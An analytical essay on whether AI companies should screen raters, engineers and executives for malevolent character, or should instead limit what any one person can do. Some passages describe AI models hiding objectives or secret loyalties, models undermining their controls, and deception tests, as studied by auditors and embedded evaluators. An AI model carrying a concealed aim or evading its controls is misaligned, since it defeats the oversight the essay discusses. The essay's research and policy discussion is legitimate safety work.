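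Background checks on employees usually cover identity, past jobs and criminal records. No leading AI company is known to test the character of its engineers or executives. American companies that wanted to do so would face legal limits. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI, a personality test that police departments use, counted as a medical examination when a retailer used it to decide promotions. Disability law allows employers to require such examinations of current staff only when the job makes them necessary.

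People in the second group shape a model's values by rating its answers or writing its rules. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests screening the raters for undesirable traits. OpenAI did something slightly similar in 2022, when it hired about 40 contractors to train a forerunner of ChatGPT and chose them partly for their ability to recognise offensive or harmful text. This tested their judgement on the task itself, which is more relevant than a personality score and harder to fake, but it would not exclude a cruel person who is good at recognising harm.

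Having several raters judge each comparison may protect against malevolent raters better than screening does. If 2% of raters are malevolent and three raters vote on each comparison, malevolent raters will be in the majority on only about 0.1% of comparisons, provided they do not conspire. With the hypothetical test of 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 0.5% of the raters who passed would still be malevolent.

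Voting does not help when one person can write an instruction that affects every answer. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The company said an employee had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission, bypassing its review process. It promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. Both measures would work regardless of the employee's motive. Althaus and Baumann worry more about future systems, where a single person, a jury or even a parliament might supply the feedback that determines what a very powerful AI values.

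Executives and controlling shareholders form the third group. In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), the management professor Michael Watkins argues for judging them by the standards the military applies to people in charge of nuclear weapons. He illustrates this with a 40-statement questionnaire, which he says is not a real instrument. Half of the statements concern drink and drugs, mood, anxiety or psychosis, and none mentions lying or taking pleasure in cruelty. A kind founder who had suffered panic attacks could therefore score worse than a callous one who had not, and the nuclear programme has the same weakness.

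### What outside evaluators examine

Oversight of AI companies grew quickly in 2026, but it examines systems and conduct, not executives' personalities. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have this access. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI followed in November with assessments by four outside organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation by models (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), but neither organisation's task includes assessing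 executives for these traits.

Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff might still notice if a senior person asked for something sinister. How much they can find out, and tell the public, depends on the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was written earlier and on formally weaker terms, states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. The reviewers had worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, so there was probably less to redact.

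Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects, more basically, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also points to close social ties between evaluators and AI companies' staff, ties that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

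Some companies now regard AI models as potential insider risks. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task. This is sensible protection against a faulty model, but it makes it more important who holds that authority.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All would set up a regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and one would also put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the measures the article describes would test the character of the people in charge, including those at the new regulator.

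### Why a founder would agree to a test

A founder who already controls a company gains little by passing a test and could lose a lot by failing one. His board may not want to know the result either, because if it appoints him despite a bad score and he later does something terrible, the score becomes evidence against the directors.

Even a board that wants to act on a screening result may lack the power to do so. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was reinstated and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. A test score is unlikely to have persuaded employees who were unmoved by the board's account of his conduct.

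Share structures can make screening even harder to enforce on founders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), a company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A separate trust elects most of the board. Directors could ask the chief executive to take a test and dismiss him if he failed, but dismissal alone would not remove his part in the founders' vote. Ordinary shareholders could not force a test or a dismissal.

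Screening could thus cover everyone except the leader, the most important person to screen. It might even strengthen a leader who uses the security team to remove employees who would have refused his orders or reported him.

The best time to agree on screening is before anyone knows who will be tested. Co-founders could adopt a screening rule before choosing a chief executive, since each would want protection from the others. Early investors and governments awarding large contracts could also require one. Rival companies might accept the same test together, so that none lost a ruthless but effective leader to a competitor. These measures would help little at companies whose founders are already in control.

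### Limiting what any leader can do

The alternative to screening is to make sure that nobody can do enormous harm alone, whatever their character. This worked well in South Korea, where nobody had to judge the president's character to stop him. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. But many of the soldiers were slow to act against the legislators, and a robot force that obeyed only the president might have cleared the building before the vote.

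*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* therefore favours limits built into AI. A model's rules against helping with coups would take priority over requests from the company's own executives or from government officials. Developers would publish the rules, and more people would have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group had exclusive access.

Auditors would also look for secret loyalties. They could search the training data for examples that favour a particular person, compare how the model treats that person's requests with how it treats other people's, and examine its internal activity for a concealed aim. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) provides some evidence that such audits can succeed. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams did, but the fourth, which could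 only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. This suggests that restricting outside evaluators' access is a serious problem. The hidden aim was also artificial, and an engineer who wanted to conceal a loyalty might hide it better.

Whistleblowers can report things that no audit covers. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers. It mainly protects employees whose job is to manage safety risks, so an administrative assistant who saw a founder abusing people might have to rely on other laws. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Such agreements would also have weakened screening,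 because former subordinates are among the best witnesses to a leader's character.

Limits on any one person's power also have drawbacks. Shared control slows decisions, which could be dangerous in an emergency, and lets one stubborn person block a good policy. Rivals can abuse the power to remove a leader. People who are supposed to check one another may fail to do so because they become friends or all owe their jobs to the same person.

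### Comparing and combining the two

Suppose that 50 ordinary employees can each copy a company's best model, and that 2% of applicants for such jobs are malevolent. The company could give applicants the hypothetical test, require two employees to approve any copying, or do both. Stealing the model would take one malevolent employee without the approval rule and two with it. The table compares the chances that the group includes that many.

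| Safeguard | Chance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 64% |
| Test only | 20% |
| Two-person approval only | 26% |
| Both | 2% |

The test and the approval rule work about equally well alone, and far better together. The 26% figure is too pessimistic, because two malevolent employees would have to find and trust each other. To fill the 50 posts, the company would reject about six applicants because of the test, and only one of those rejections would be correct. The approval rule doesn't require accusing anyone, and the company could use it now, whereas the test does not exist yet and could take decades to validate.

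Neither safeguard is much use against a chief executive who can abolish the rule or order both employees to approve the copy. A company's charter could instead list acts that suspend a leader's authority while outsiders investigate, such as ordering engineers to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, switching off access logs or punishing a whistleblower. The investigators could then gather the kind of evidence that screening relies on, including accounts from people who used to work for him. An honest founder may be more willing to accept such a list than a test that might wrongly flag him. The list will bind him later only if someone he cannot dismiss can enforce it.
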